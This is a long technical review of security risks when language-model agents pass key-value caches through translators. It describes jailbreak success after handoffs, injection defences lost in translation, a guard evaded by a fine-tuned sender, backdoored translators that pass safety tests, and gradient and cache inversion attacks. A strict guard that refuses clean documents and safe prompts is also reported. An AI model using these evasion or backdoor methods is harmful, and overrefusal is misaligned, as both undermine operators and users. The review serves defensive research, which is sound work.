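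Fitting the translator on chat conversations, which seems natural for a chat product, increased the gains from templates and repeated switching in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of the effects also appeared when the two models came from different families and when the larger model was the sender.

Heo and colleagues' regression kept only 41.6 per cent of native accuracy on the Ministral pair. Baser and colleagues traced that failure to the way the keys were rotated for position. With the receiver's own rotation, the pair scored 68.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 72.2 per cent natively. The pair is therefore usable, but Ministral was the only family in which all eight translators increased harmful answers.

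These models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. An automatic judge scored the answers, and a second judge agreed with it on nearly every significant effect.

### An injection defence that doesn't survive the handoff

The retailer is more likely to meet planted instructions than harmful requests from its own employees. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best open defences against planted instructions. It marks every input with a role, using one for the user's request and another for untrusted material such as a web page, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted part.

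For example, the user might ask for a summary of a review that also contains an unrelated question about yoga. The training data pairs a preferred answer, which summarises the review, with a rejected one, which answers the yoga question. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the material, because a model that had seen them only at the end learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. On AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent.

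Baser and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version, Meta-SecAlign-8B, as a main agent that delegates its reading. An ordinary Llama 3.2 3B read the user's task and the untrusted material, and one of the eight Llama translators converted its cache. The prompts kept the defence's role markers. The first test, AlpacaFarm, used 208 documents, each containing an instruction to print "Hacked!". The instruction had eight variants, which differed in wording, position and use of fake markers. The second test used 3,000 items from TaskTracker, whose planted tasks included coding requests and harmful questions.

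| Who reads the prompt | Who answers | AlpacaFarm instructions followed | TaskTracker instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3B, four default translators | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Llama 3B, *Swarm Telepathy* translator fitted on chat | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| Undefended Llama 8B, no translator | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
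| Undefended Llama 8B | Undefended Llama 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |

The handoff removed most of the protection, even though the attacker knew nothing about the models or the translator. One translator kept the AlpacaFarm rate down to 1.9 per cent, but not because the receiver resisted the attack. With that translator, the receiver refused the whole request in about half or more of the prompts that used fake markers, and it still followed 20.1 per cent of the TaskTracker instructions.

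The fourth row is a control for translation error, because Meta-SecAlign-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and can use that model's cache directly. It kept its native scores on the capability tests, but on AlpacaFarm the rate at which it followed instructions was only 2.8 points lower than the undefended model's rate alone. Natively, the defence lowers that rate by 34.3 points (from 34.7 to 0.4), so about 92 per cent of its effect was lost when the other model read the input. On TaskTracker, about 78 per cent was lost. Most of this defence must therefore lie in how the model encodes a prompt, with only a small part in how it answers from one.

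A more accurate translator would not solve the problem, because the control had no translation error and still failed. A translator fitted for Meta-SecAlign-8B might carry over more of the defence than the ones Baser and colleagues used, which were fitted for the undefended Llama model.

The control also replaced the encoding of the whole prompt, including the user's trusted instruction. A coordinator might do better if it itself encoded the instruction and accepted a cache only for the web page. No published translator supports this arrangement, and Baser and colleagues expect that it wouldn't preserve the defence.

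### Correcting the translated cache

The simplest repair is to include refusals in the data used to fit the translator. Baser and colleagues refitted the Qwen ridge translator on web text plus 500 conversations in which the model refuses a harmful request. With a sender that doesn't refuse, harmful answers fell from 51.6 to about 32 per cent. The rate is 20.5 per cent when the receiver reads the input itself, so refitting removed roughly 60 per cent of the increase. The rest remained because the translator passes on what the sender encoded, including a readiness to comply. The receiver's predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse.

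*To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VReparo, which corrects the cache after it arrives. For each head in each layer, VReparo learns a matrix and a fixed offset that move the received values towards those the receiver would have computed itself. A penalty discourages larger changes than necessary, and a test on safe prompts limits the strength of the correction so that the receiver doesn't start refusing ordinary requests. VReparo was designed to repair accidental changes when variants of one model share a cache.

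The correction worked fairly well when Baser and colleagues placed it after their translators. The success rate of the role-play template on Qwen3 32B fell from 54.7 to 27.7 per cent, close to the native 26.4 per cent. But when the sender had no refusals, Qwen3 32B still answered between 26.7 and 56.2 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the translator, compared with 18.8 per cent natively. Prompts optimised with knowledge of the correction succeeded against Qwen 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when Qwen read them itself. The correction also occasionally damaged the receiver. With one Llama translator, maths accuracy fell from 42.8 to 5.6 per cent.

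### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues' own defence, HandoffGuard, also corrects the cache on arrival, but they trained it against a hostile sender. At each layer, it joins a token's keys and values from all heads into one long list and adds a correction:

[k; v] ← [k; v] + r U GELU(D [k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

The matrix D reduces the list to 64 numbers, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and U expands the 64 numbers back to full length. The factor r scales the correction to the size of the token's entries. The correction is called low-rank because everything passes through 64 numbers. For a receiver with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each, the list has 2,048 numbers, and a full matrix would have about 4.2 million entries per layer, while D and U together have about 262,000. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. On long prompts the guard takes 3.6 to 8.2 per cent as long as a native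 prefill, so most of the time saved by the handoff remains.

The training goal is for the receiver to reply as it would have if it had read the prompt itself. The researchers first record the receiver's native reply y\* to each prompt x. They then adjust D and U to minimise the difference between its native word probabilities and those it produces from the corrected cache, over the first 32 tokens:

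Σₜ KL( P(next word | x, y\* so far) ‖ P(next word | corrected cache, y\* so far) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the receiver would natively begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", with a probability of 90 per cent, and with "Sure" otherwise. If the handoff changes these figures to 20 and 80 per cent, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

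and training pushes it towards zero. For a harmless request, the native reply is a helpful answer, so the same formula teaches the guard to leave helpfulness alone. Thirty-two tokens may be enough because the first few words of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses.

The training set contained 400 harmful, 400 harmless and 200 borderline prompts. The researchers trained the standard guard on caches from both an ordinary sender and one that doesn't refuse. For a stricter version, they also perturbed the sender's input embeddings in the direction most likely to produce a compliant answer. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests answered when the sender doesn't refuse.

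| Receiver | Native | No guard | Standard guard | Strict guard | Strict guard, sender trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |

The standard guard brings the receiver within 4.5 points of its native behaviour with very little loss of usefulness. The receiver's MMLU score fell by at most 1.8 points compared with an unguarded handoff, its maths score rose, and it refused about as many safe prompts as it does natively. The strict guard reduces usefulness more. With it, the Llama model refused 14.0 per cent of safe prompts, up from 6.8 per cent natively, and 87.4 per cent of harmless requests that used a role-play template.

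The researchers tested the guards against the same altered senders they used in training, so a different one might do better. The protection also depends on the translator. When Baser and colleagues moved the strict Qwen guard to a CacheBridge translator, the rate was 33.8 per cent without retraining and 19.6 per cent with it. On Llama, the guards made one family of jailbreak templates more effective than it was natively.

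The last column shows the most serious weakness. An attacker who has the guard's weights can fine-tune the sender to get past it, and 300 training steps were enough. Against Qwen3 32B, this attack succeeded slightly more often with the guard (87.5 per cent) than without it (80.0 per cent). When the attacker trained the sender the same way but without access to the guard, the strict guard held the success rate to 12.1 per cent on Qwen and 9.2 per cent on Llama. The guard's weights therefore have to stay secret, and the credit company, which already knows the retailer's open-weight model, shouldn't receive a copy of the guard.

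The fine-tuned sender makes the receiver comply without suppressing its refusal direction. On a scale where 1 is the receiver's average along that direction for harmful prompts and 0 is its average for harmless ones, an ordinary sender without refusals lowered the score to between 0.20 and 0.41. The guard restored it to about 0.7, close to its native level. The fine-tuned sender left the score at 0.71 or higher and instead made the receiver open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Because the receiver complied while its hidden states still marked the request as harmful, an alarm based only on the refusal direction would have missed the attack.

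### Why HandoffGuard only refuses injections

Baser and colleagues also ran the Llama guards on the AlpacaFarm injections, without retraining them. The standard guard reduced the share of planted instructions that Meta-SecAlign-8B followed from 29.6 to 10.0 per cent, and the strict guard reduced it to zero. However, the guarded model often refused to do anything, whereas a model that had kept its injection defence would ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task. With the strict guard, the model refused to act on 94 per cent of the documents with planted instructions and 18 per cent of the clean ones.

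This is probably because the guard learned from harmful requests, and "Hacked!" resembles one. Refusing is safer than obeying, but anyone who can post a product review could then stop the retailer's coordinator from answering. An instruction to describe the supplier as financially sound doesn't resemble a harmful request, so the guard might let it through. The tests didn't include such an instruction. A guard trained on planted instructions, with Meta-SecAlign-8B's native replies as the training target, might restore more of the defence, but Baser and colleagues leave that to future work.

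### Why federated defences miss the problem

Most defences from federated learning look for participants that don't follow the agreed procedure. Here, the web agent runs the right model on the right page and sends the exact cache it produces, so authentication and recomputation find nothing wrong. Screening for unusual messages can't help much either, because the threshold comes from honest translated caches, which already have the fault.

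Comparing peers wouldn't help, because redundant copies of the web agent would all encode the planted instruction the same way. An anchor like FLTrust's could expose the difference, but only if the coordinator computed its own cache of the page.

A federated server can test the merged model's refusals before anyone uses the model, but the coordinator's behaviour depends on which model read the input and which translator converted the cache. A retailer that has tested only the coordinator knows little about how safely it will act after a handoff, and would need to test every combination of model and translator it uses.

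The sender without refusals is a partial exception, because attestation could reveal that the credit company was running an altered model. But ordinary senders caused harm in 13 of the 24 settings, and they would pass attestation.

### Having the receiver read untrusted text itself

The most dependable remedy is native inference for anything an outsider could have written. The web agent would find the relevant pages and send their text to the coordinator, which would read it in the role reserved for untrusted material. The coordinator must not keep the web agent's cache of those pages, because it would still attend to it when answering.

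The coordinator may lose no time by reading a short review or e-mail itself. The delay becomes substantial only for long reports. Tao and colleagues compared the time to the first word of an answer when DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 reused its predecessor's cache and when it read the text itself. With a typical input of 14,300 tokens, reuse was about five times as fast. With 7,700 tokens it was 2.5 times as fast, but with 1,700 tokens it was slower than reading, because loading the cache took longer than computing it. These timings don't include the sender's own prefill.

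Reading only part of the input again is harder to do safely. *DroidSpeak* (2024) found that reusing another model's cache reduces accuracy in only a small subset of layers, so an operator could recompute those layers and keep the rest. But the layers that matter for accuracy may not be the ones that matter for refusals. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time, the first layer of Qwen2.5 7B alone accounted for the loss of 68.8 per cent of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each had a noticeable effect. An operator would have to use safety tests to choose which layers to recompute, and for a model like Yi that might be most of them.

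The retailer has an easier option for its in-house agents. Because the web agent and the coordinator run the same model, it could install the injection-resistant version on both. If the web agent also arranges its prompt as the coordinator would, with the same role markers, its cache should match the one the coordinator would have computed and carry most of the resistance. Baser and colleagues didn't test an injection-resistant sender, but their control and Tao and colleagues' experiment both suggest that a cache preserves how the model that computed it handles instructions.

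Developers could instead try to train the part of the model that answers to resist injections. *ICaRus* freezes the part of a model that produces the cache and fine-tunes only the part that reads it. It does this for efficiency, so that several specialised models can share one cache. Injection training done the same way would not depend on a cache written by a fine-tuned model, but it might be less effective, because Meta-SecAlign-8B gets most of its protection from the encoding.

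Meta-SecAlign-8B still followed 2.1 per cent of the TaskTracker instructions when it read them itself, so the coordinator shouldn't be able to place a large order without an employee's approval. The retailer isn't allowed to see the credit agent's records, so it can't have the coordinator read them directly. It could instead ask the company for a written report and have the coordinator read that as untrusted text. The company could still lie about the missed payments, but the coordinator's own training would apply to any instructions hidden in the report.

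## Protecting the translator between two models

A bad translator affects every message that passes through it until someone replaces it. Training a translator resembles federated learning, so attacks and defences from that field apply more directly to the translator than to single messages.

### How one client can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds while it handled other pictures normally. They also made a keyboard model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", a backdoor that an advertiser might profit from.

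Averaging normally protects against this. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, one of the model's parameters stands at 2.0, and the backdoor needs it to be 2.3. Near the end of training, the honest updates roughly cancel out. If the attacker sends +0.3, the server divides it by ten and the parameter moves only to 2.03. In model replacement, the attacker multiplies the update by ten and sends +3, so the parameter lands on 2.3. In general, an attacker who wants the model w to become X sends n(X − w), and the server computes

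w_new = w + (1/n)[n(X − w) + sum of honest updates] ≈ X

In the hospital example, adding the malicious +284 ruined the model through the same arithmetic. Here, X is accurate on ordinary inputs, so an accuracy test does not detect the problem.

Clipping with a limit of 0.5 reduces the attacker's +3 to +0.5, which moves the parameter by 0.05. The attacker then needs six rounds instead of one to make the same change, or more if honest clients partly reverse it between rounds.

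In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, one scaled update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing ordinary accuracy, and the backdoor faded gradually. On images, an attacker with 1 per cent of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent but could only poison their data. Clipping and random noise together still let some backdoors through when attackers made up 5 per cent of a round's participants. Settings strict enough to stop them also made the model noticeably worse at its normal task.

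*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared defences under the same conditions, with a tenth of the clients malicious. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 images with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

| Server's rule | Scaled updates in one round | Ordinary-sized updates over many rounds | Many rounds, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
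| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

Clipping defeats model replacement but barely slows a patient attacker. Krum is weak against model replacement because the scaled malicious updates lie close to one another, so it treats them as the consensus. The last column somewhat understates how well the defences work, since the optimised trigger already worked on the clean model up to 60 per cent of the time. The patient attack probably matters more in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in working systems.

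Adding attackers also strengthens a backdoor, raising its success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting, according to *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026). The paper found that the extra attackers accounted for most of the gain that researchers had long attributed to having several clients each train on one piece of the trigger. With four attackers among 100 clients, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.5 per cent under clipping and noise, 20.6 per cent under FLTrust, and 9.4 per cent under Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best.

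FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise, performed very differently in the two evaluations. With FLAME in place, the attack success rate was 28 per cent in Lian, Zeng and Wang's test and 84 per cent in Dao and colleagues'. A good result for a defence in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

A translator can become unsafe without an attacker. Huzaifa and colleagues trained links between frozen language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The links pass up to 80 of the sender's hidden states into the receiver's input, where the text of a message would normally go. They tested three layouts: a planner and a solver; a planner, a refiner and a solver in sequence; and two experts that feed a summariser.

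The table shows harmful compliance, scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over four collections of harmful requests. The last column shows the average score on a set of maths problems.

| How the agents communicate | Two agents | Three in sequence | Experts and summariser | Average | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.4 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 63.5% |
| Links trained on harmless maths | 31.1 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 67.2% |
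| The same, with 10% harmful examples | 49.2 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 58.2 | 46.7% |
| Links retrained on harmful examples only | 78.3 | 67.0 | 81.6 | 75.6 | 30.7% |
| Links trained by a reward-based attack | 81.3 | 53.6 | 95.9 | 76.9 | 71.0% |

Harmless training alone roughly quadrupled the average. In the cache handoffs that Baser and colleagues tested, the receiver never read most of the prompt, but here every agent also received the question in words. An agent that reads a harmful request in words may therefore still not refuse it if a latent message comes with it.

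In the two-agent system, the probability that the receiver would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 when it received a text message, 0.94 with an untrained latent link, and 0.29 with a trained one. The drop therefore came from the training, not from the use of a latent channel. The receiver could still refuse. When Huzaifa and colleagues forced its first word to be "Sorry", harmful compliance dropped from 31.1 to 1.6. An operator can't use this as a defence, because replies to ordinary requests would also begin with "Sorry".

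The likely cause is the training objective. For each question, training adjusted the link to minimise

−log P(reference answer | question, link output)

Every reference answer solved a maths problem, so the link had no examples where refusing was right and learned to push the receiver towards answering. When training instead rewarded the system for its own correct answers to harmless problems, harmful compliance was 7.9, 19.6 and 5.7 in the three layouts, and maths scores were higher too. Anyone who trains a link should probably start with this change, since it makes the system safer with no apparent loss of accuracy.

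The absolute rates may be somewhat high, because the prompt for harmful requests told the answering agent to respond "directly and completely". The retailer's ridge translator also learns to match caches, not to produce answers, so its training doesn't create this particular incentive.

### Poisoned training

The 10 per cent poisoning attack is often visible in the maths score, which fell by 44.8 points with the experts and summariser but by only 1.4 points with two agents. Huzaifa and colleagues varied the amount of poison in two layouts. Raising it to 20 per cent increased harmful compliance to 69 and 78, and adding more had little further effect. They tested nothing between zero and 10 per cent, so the results don't establish a safe level of contamination.

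The reward-based attack requires control of the training process, but it scores the system's own replies and needs no examples of harmful answers, so a search of the training data wouldn't find any. After the attack, average maths accuracy rose slightly, while accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 36.4 to 33.6 per cent. An operator who checked only whether the system still worked would probably approve it.

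An attacker doesn't need to retrain every link. In the three-agent sequence, retraining only the link into the solver on harmful examples gave a score of 70.0, compared with 67.0 for retraining both links. In the setup with experts and a summariser, retraining one link was nearly as effective as retraining two.

### A backdoor that looks like an improvement

Baser and colleagues planted a backdoor in cache translators, meant to stop the receiver from refusing prompts that contained a trigger. They assumed an attacker who could supply training data, the two sums used to fit a ridge translator, or the finished file, but who didn't know which texts the operator would use.

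When an attacker poisoned the default ridge translator for Qwen3 32B, the receiver answered between 38.3 and 49.2 per cent of HarmBench requests that contained the trigger, depending on how heavily the attacker weighted the poison. It answered 20.8 per cent of the same prompts with a clean translator. Poisoning did not lower general-knowledge or maths scores, and it reduced the measure of fit by only 0.02 to 0.03.

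Without the trigger, the backdoored translator looked safer than the clean one. The receiver answered about 13.5 per cent of harmful requests through the backdoored translator and 22.1 per cent through the clean one. A retailer that tested both and picked the one with fewer harmful answers would have chosen the backdoored one.

The attack worked on ridge and small-network translators in all three model families, and on five of the six *Swarm Telepathy* translators. CacheBridge resisted best because it uses many small regressions, each with too few inputs to absorb the poison without disturbing its normal behaviour. On the Llama pair and in one Ministral setting, poisoned CacheBridge translators lost at least 24 points in maths, which an operator would notice.

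These backdoors only disabled refusals. The retailer has more reason to fear a backdoor that is triggered by a supplier's name and makes that supplier's debts look smaller. No published test appears to cover that case.

### Controlling the data and the file

Correct training examples are easier to obtain for a cache translator than for most models, because each example is a text and the caches that the two models compute from it, without any labeling. If the credit company's model is open-weight, the retailer can choose the texts and compute both caches itself. Heo and colleagues needed only 500 web texts and about an hour per pair of models, so there is little reason to accept a finished translator from outside. A hostile web page among the texts should do little harm, because the models still produce correct caches for it.

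If the company keeps its model private, it has to supply the sender's caches, but the retailer should still choose the texts and compute the coordinator's caches. This should block Baser and colleagues' attack, which pairs some prompts with false receiver caches. Nobody has tested whether false sender caches alone could do similar damage. The retailer should also refuse the two sums unless they come with the examples used to compute them.

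Another advantage of ridge regression is that the same data and settings always give the same matrix, apart from rounding, so a second employee or an outside auditor can repeat the fit and compare the results. A neural-network link is harder to reproduce because its training also depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes how people download LoRA adapters, compact files that modify a larger model, and often deploy them after only a quick check. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of these adapters. If translators, which are also small model files, spread in the same way, their users will face the same problem.

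Once the retailer approves a translator, it should sign the file and a record of both models' versions, the training data, the code and the test results. The coordinator can then reject any other translator, as well as caches from a sender model that the record doesn't cover. The signature prevents anyone from swapping the translator later, but it can't show that the translator was trained honestly. The retailer should also keep earlier versions of the translator. If it withdraws a version, it has to delete any stored caches which that version converted.

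### Testing the assembled system after each refit

The retailer has to repeat its safety tests of the sender, translator and coordinator together whenever it refits the translator or updates either model. It can send the same harmful requests and planted instructions through the translator and as text, then compare the results. With 200 requests, a rise like the one from 4.4% to 31.1% would be obvious, because harmful answers would increase from about 9 to about 62. As a first check, the retailer can measure how likely the coordinator is to open with a refusal, which takes less computation because it needs only one word of output per request.

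Random tests are unlikely to find a trigger. If it appears in one ordinary prompt in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 test prompts include it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they use inputs that an attacker might care about, such as suppliers' names or the credit company's standard phrases. They should also try fragments of possible triggers. When Lian, Zeng and Wang's attackers had each trained on one piece of a trigger, the best single piece was typically 86 per cent as effective as the whole, compared with only 19 per cent when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. Control over the training data is therefore a better protection against backdoors than any test of the finished file.

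### Repairing a compromised translator

Huzaifa and colleagues also repaired their compromised links without changing the agents. Their method retrains the link itself, whereas HandoffGuard and VReparo correct a translator's output. Training runs for 300 steps, alternating between harmful requests and maths problems. The system loses reward if it complies with a harmful request or fails to open its response to one with a refusal, and it gains reward for answering a maths problem correctly. Each repair ran on a single GPU.

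Across three attacks and three layouts, average harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8, well below the 27.9 for unattacked links. Average maths accuracy was 67.4 per cent, almost the same as for unattacked links, and science accuracy was 33.6 per cent, compared with 36.4. In one two-agent case, science accuracy fell to 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing on a four-option test.

The repair used training requests from one of the four safety tests and the judge from another, so the average across all four overstates its effect. Harmful compliance still fell on the other two, from 73 to 6.5 on HarmBench and from 69 to 3.6 on JailbreakBench, which is strong evidence that the repair generalises to other direct requests. The paper doesn't report whether repaired systems refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the attacks used a trigger, so the repair may not remove a backdoor.

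Results from federated learning give some reason to doubt that a small set of trusted data can clean a backdoored model. Lian, Zeng and Wang tried to clean backdoored image models with 100 trusted images. Ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoors in place, as did fine-pruning, which also removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, lowered the attack's success rate to between 12 and 58 per cent but reduced normal accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points.

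If the retailer suspects a backdoor, it should go back to a version whose training data it trusts, or fit a new translator. Repair is more useful for a link that is expensive to retrain, or one that harmless training has made too compliant. Huzaifa and colleagues don't report repairing an unattacked link, but the method should work the same way.

### When several organisations train one translator

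Several retailers might share the work of training a translator between the same two models. If the translator is a neural network, each retailer could train a copy and send its update to a server, as in federated learning. The server could then apply robust aggregation directly, as long as enough retailers take part for the chosen rule to work.

Ridge regression needs more care, because adding up everyone's sums is as fragile as plain averaging. Take a translator with a single weight, which is the total of xy divided by the total of x². Three honest retailers each send totals of 100 for x² and 200 for xy, so each one's data gives a weight of 2. A fourth sends 900 and −900. The pooled weight becomes

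(600 − 900) / (300 + 900) = −0.25

Limiting each participant's total for x² to 100 would bring the weight back to 1.25. If the retailers instead fitted four separate weights and took the median, they would get 2. The same approach could work for full matrices, since fits from honest participants describe the same two models and should be fairly similar. Nobody appears to have tried it, and it would probably lose some accuracy because each fit uses less data.

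Pooled sums do have one advantage over federated updates, which is that they are easy to undo. If the group keeps each participant's contribution separately, it can remove participant k exactly:

W without k = (XᵀX − XₖᵀXₖ + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY − XₖᵀYₖ)

The group also has to recompute the averages used for centring.

Robust rules assume that most contributions are clean, and honest participants can break that assumption by accident. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten honest clients jointly fine-tune 7-billion-parameter language models on data that an outsider had poisoned. When the poison was spread across all the clients and made up 2 per cent of the data, the backdoor worked more than 70 per cent of the time. Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero while fewer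 than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed beyond that. If every retailer downloaded the same public question-and-answer dataset, one poisoned source could affect them all. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored, so these results may not cover the worst attacks.

The group also has to decide who runs the server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a dishonest server can plant a backdoor itself. Planting one was harder when the clients trained a smaller adapter, which fits with CacheBridge's resistance. This suggests choosing the smallest translator that works well enough.

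Participants could guard against a dishonest server by signing their updates, sharing them with one another and recomputing the combined result. They then couldn't use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this method also prevents anyone from tracing a bad update to its sender. A few known companies that train on public text can reasonably do without secure aggregation, because they have little to hide from one another.

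## Limiting what a latent message reveals

Agents that answer real questions often handle private information, unlike companies that train a translator on public text. The sales agent's cache contains the retailer's sales figures, while the credit agent's cache contains loan records that the retailer has no permission to read. If the credit agent's cache leaks from the retailer's servers, the retailer may disclose other people's secrets without ever seeing them. It therefore has to protect the caches it receives as well as the ones it sends.

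### Recovering training data from an update

Federated learning keeps each client's data on that client's machine, but the updates a client sends can still reveal the data. Clients compute their updates from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how fast the model's error would grow if that parameter increased. In gradient inversion, an attacker who knows the model searches for data that would have produced the gradient a client sent.

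Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace the method to Ligeng Zhu and colleagues. In 2019 they started from a guess at the input x and its label y, and adjusted both to minimise

d(∇L(x, y), g\*)

Here g\* is the gradient the attacker observed, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient the guess would produce, and d measures the distance between them. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues recovered much better pictures by minimising

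1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g\*) + λ TV(x)

The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours smooth, natural-looking pictures.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to search. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a patient's stay as w·x + b, where x lists the patient's age, previous admissions and whether they smoke. A 71-year-old smoker with three previous admissions is (71, 3, 1). If the model predicts 5.9 days and the patient stays 6, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (5.9 − 6) = −0.2 for b, and −0.2 times x for w. Dividing one by the other gives the patient's record exactly:

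(−14.2, −0.6, −0.2) / −0.2 = (71, 3, 1)

This division no longer recovers a patient's data when the batch includes a second patient. The second patient is a 50-year-old non-smoker with no previous admissions, whose stay the model overestimates by 0.15 days. This adds 0.3 to the gradient for b and (15, 0, 0) to the gradient for w. The totals are then 0.1 for b and (0.8, −0.6, −0.2) for w, and dividing the w total by the b total gives (8, −6, −2), which matches neither patient.

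A network with many neurons gives the attacker more information, because each neuron may respond to some patients and not to others. If one neuron responds only to the smoker, the server can recover that record by division. It can then calculate what the smoker contributed to the other neurons and subtract it. In the example, this leaves 0.3 and (15, 0, 0), which reveals the second patient. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) used such a chain of subtractions to recover 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128, with a server that only observed honest updates.

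Their network had just two layers and random starting weights, and each client took a single training step. Federated clients usually take several steps, which obscures the relationship between the update and the data. *CENSOR* (2025) notes that researchers had also tested most earlier attacks only at the very start of training.

Valadi and colleagues tested more realistic models but still favoured the attacker, using one photograph per update and supplying the correct label. The attacker recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image models, and nothing useful from three object detectors that clients trained in the normal way. But the tests did not cover servers that tamper with the model, or attackers who have learned what the clients' pictures tend to look like.

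The reassuring results also cover only pictures. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that extend to language models and combine several rounds of training. Tables of personal records may be more exposed than photographs, since Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers whose joint project on heart-failure patients ended without an extension after the privacy regulator warned about gradient inversion. That project used tabular data, so the results for photographs don't show that the regulator was wrong.

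### Why a latent message reveals more

A latent message encodes one input, usually with an entry for each token in the original order. An observer therefore does not have to separate the effects of many examples, as they would with a federated update.

Word embeddings offer no protection, because anyone with the model's lookup table can find the matching row. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different inputs almost never produce the same later hidden states either, even though each state blends information from many words. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no matches. The proof treats the model's numbers as exact, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that real models store them with limited precision, but the comparisons suggest that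 this rarely matters.

If every set of hidden states has only one possible source text, the remaining obstacle, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), is finding that text efficiently. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the observer can identify the tokens one at a time, in order. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token documents, but identifying the right one token by token takes at most 50 million guesses. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

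The same idea works on caches. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 1,000 real chat prompts from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The score measures how well the recovered words match the original in order, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | What the observer needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the first layer's equations backwards | First-layer cache, model weights | 0.00 |
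| Guess each token and compare caches | Any one layer's cache, model weights | 0.44–0.83 |
| The same, with a threshold tuned on known prompts | The same, and caches of known prompts | 0.99 |
| Have the model repeat what it has read | The whole cache, a working copy of the model | 0.45 |

The first method fails here because the model's keys and values have fewer dimensions than the hidden states they are computed from, but it worked almost perfectly on two other models. The last method matters to the retailer because its coordinator already holds the credit agent's cache and can send e-mails. An attacker who planted an instruction in a web page could try to make the coordinator repeat the loan records in an e-mail to an outsider, without needing access to the cache.

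An observer who doesn't know the model does much worse. Luo and colleagues recovered nothing when they attacked one model with the weights of an unrelated model. When they used the weights of the target's base model, the tuned method scored 0.87 on the first layer but only 0.12 on a middle layer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes a similar attack on the hidden states that one machine passes to another when a model is split between them. This attack can also transfer from a model to its fine-tuned versions.

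### Translation makes a private model's cache readable

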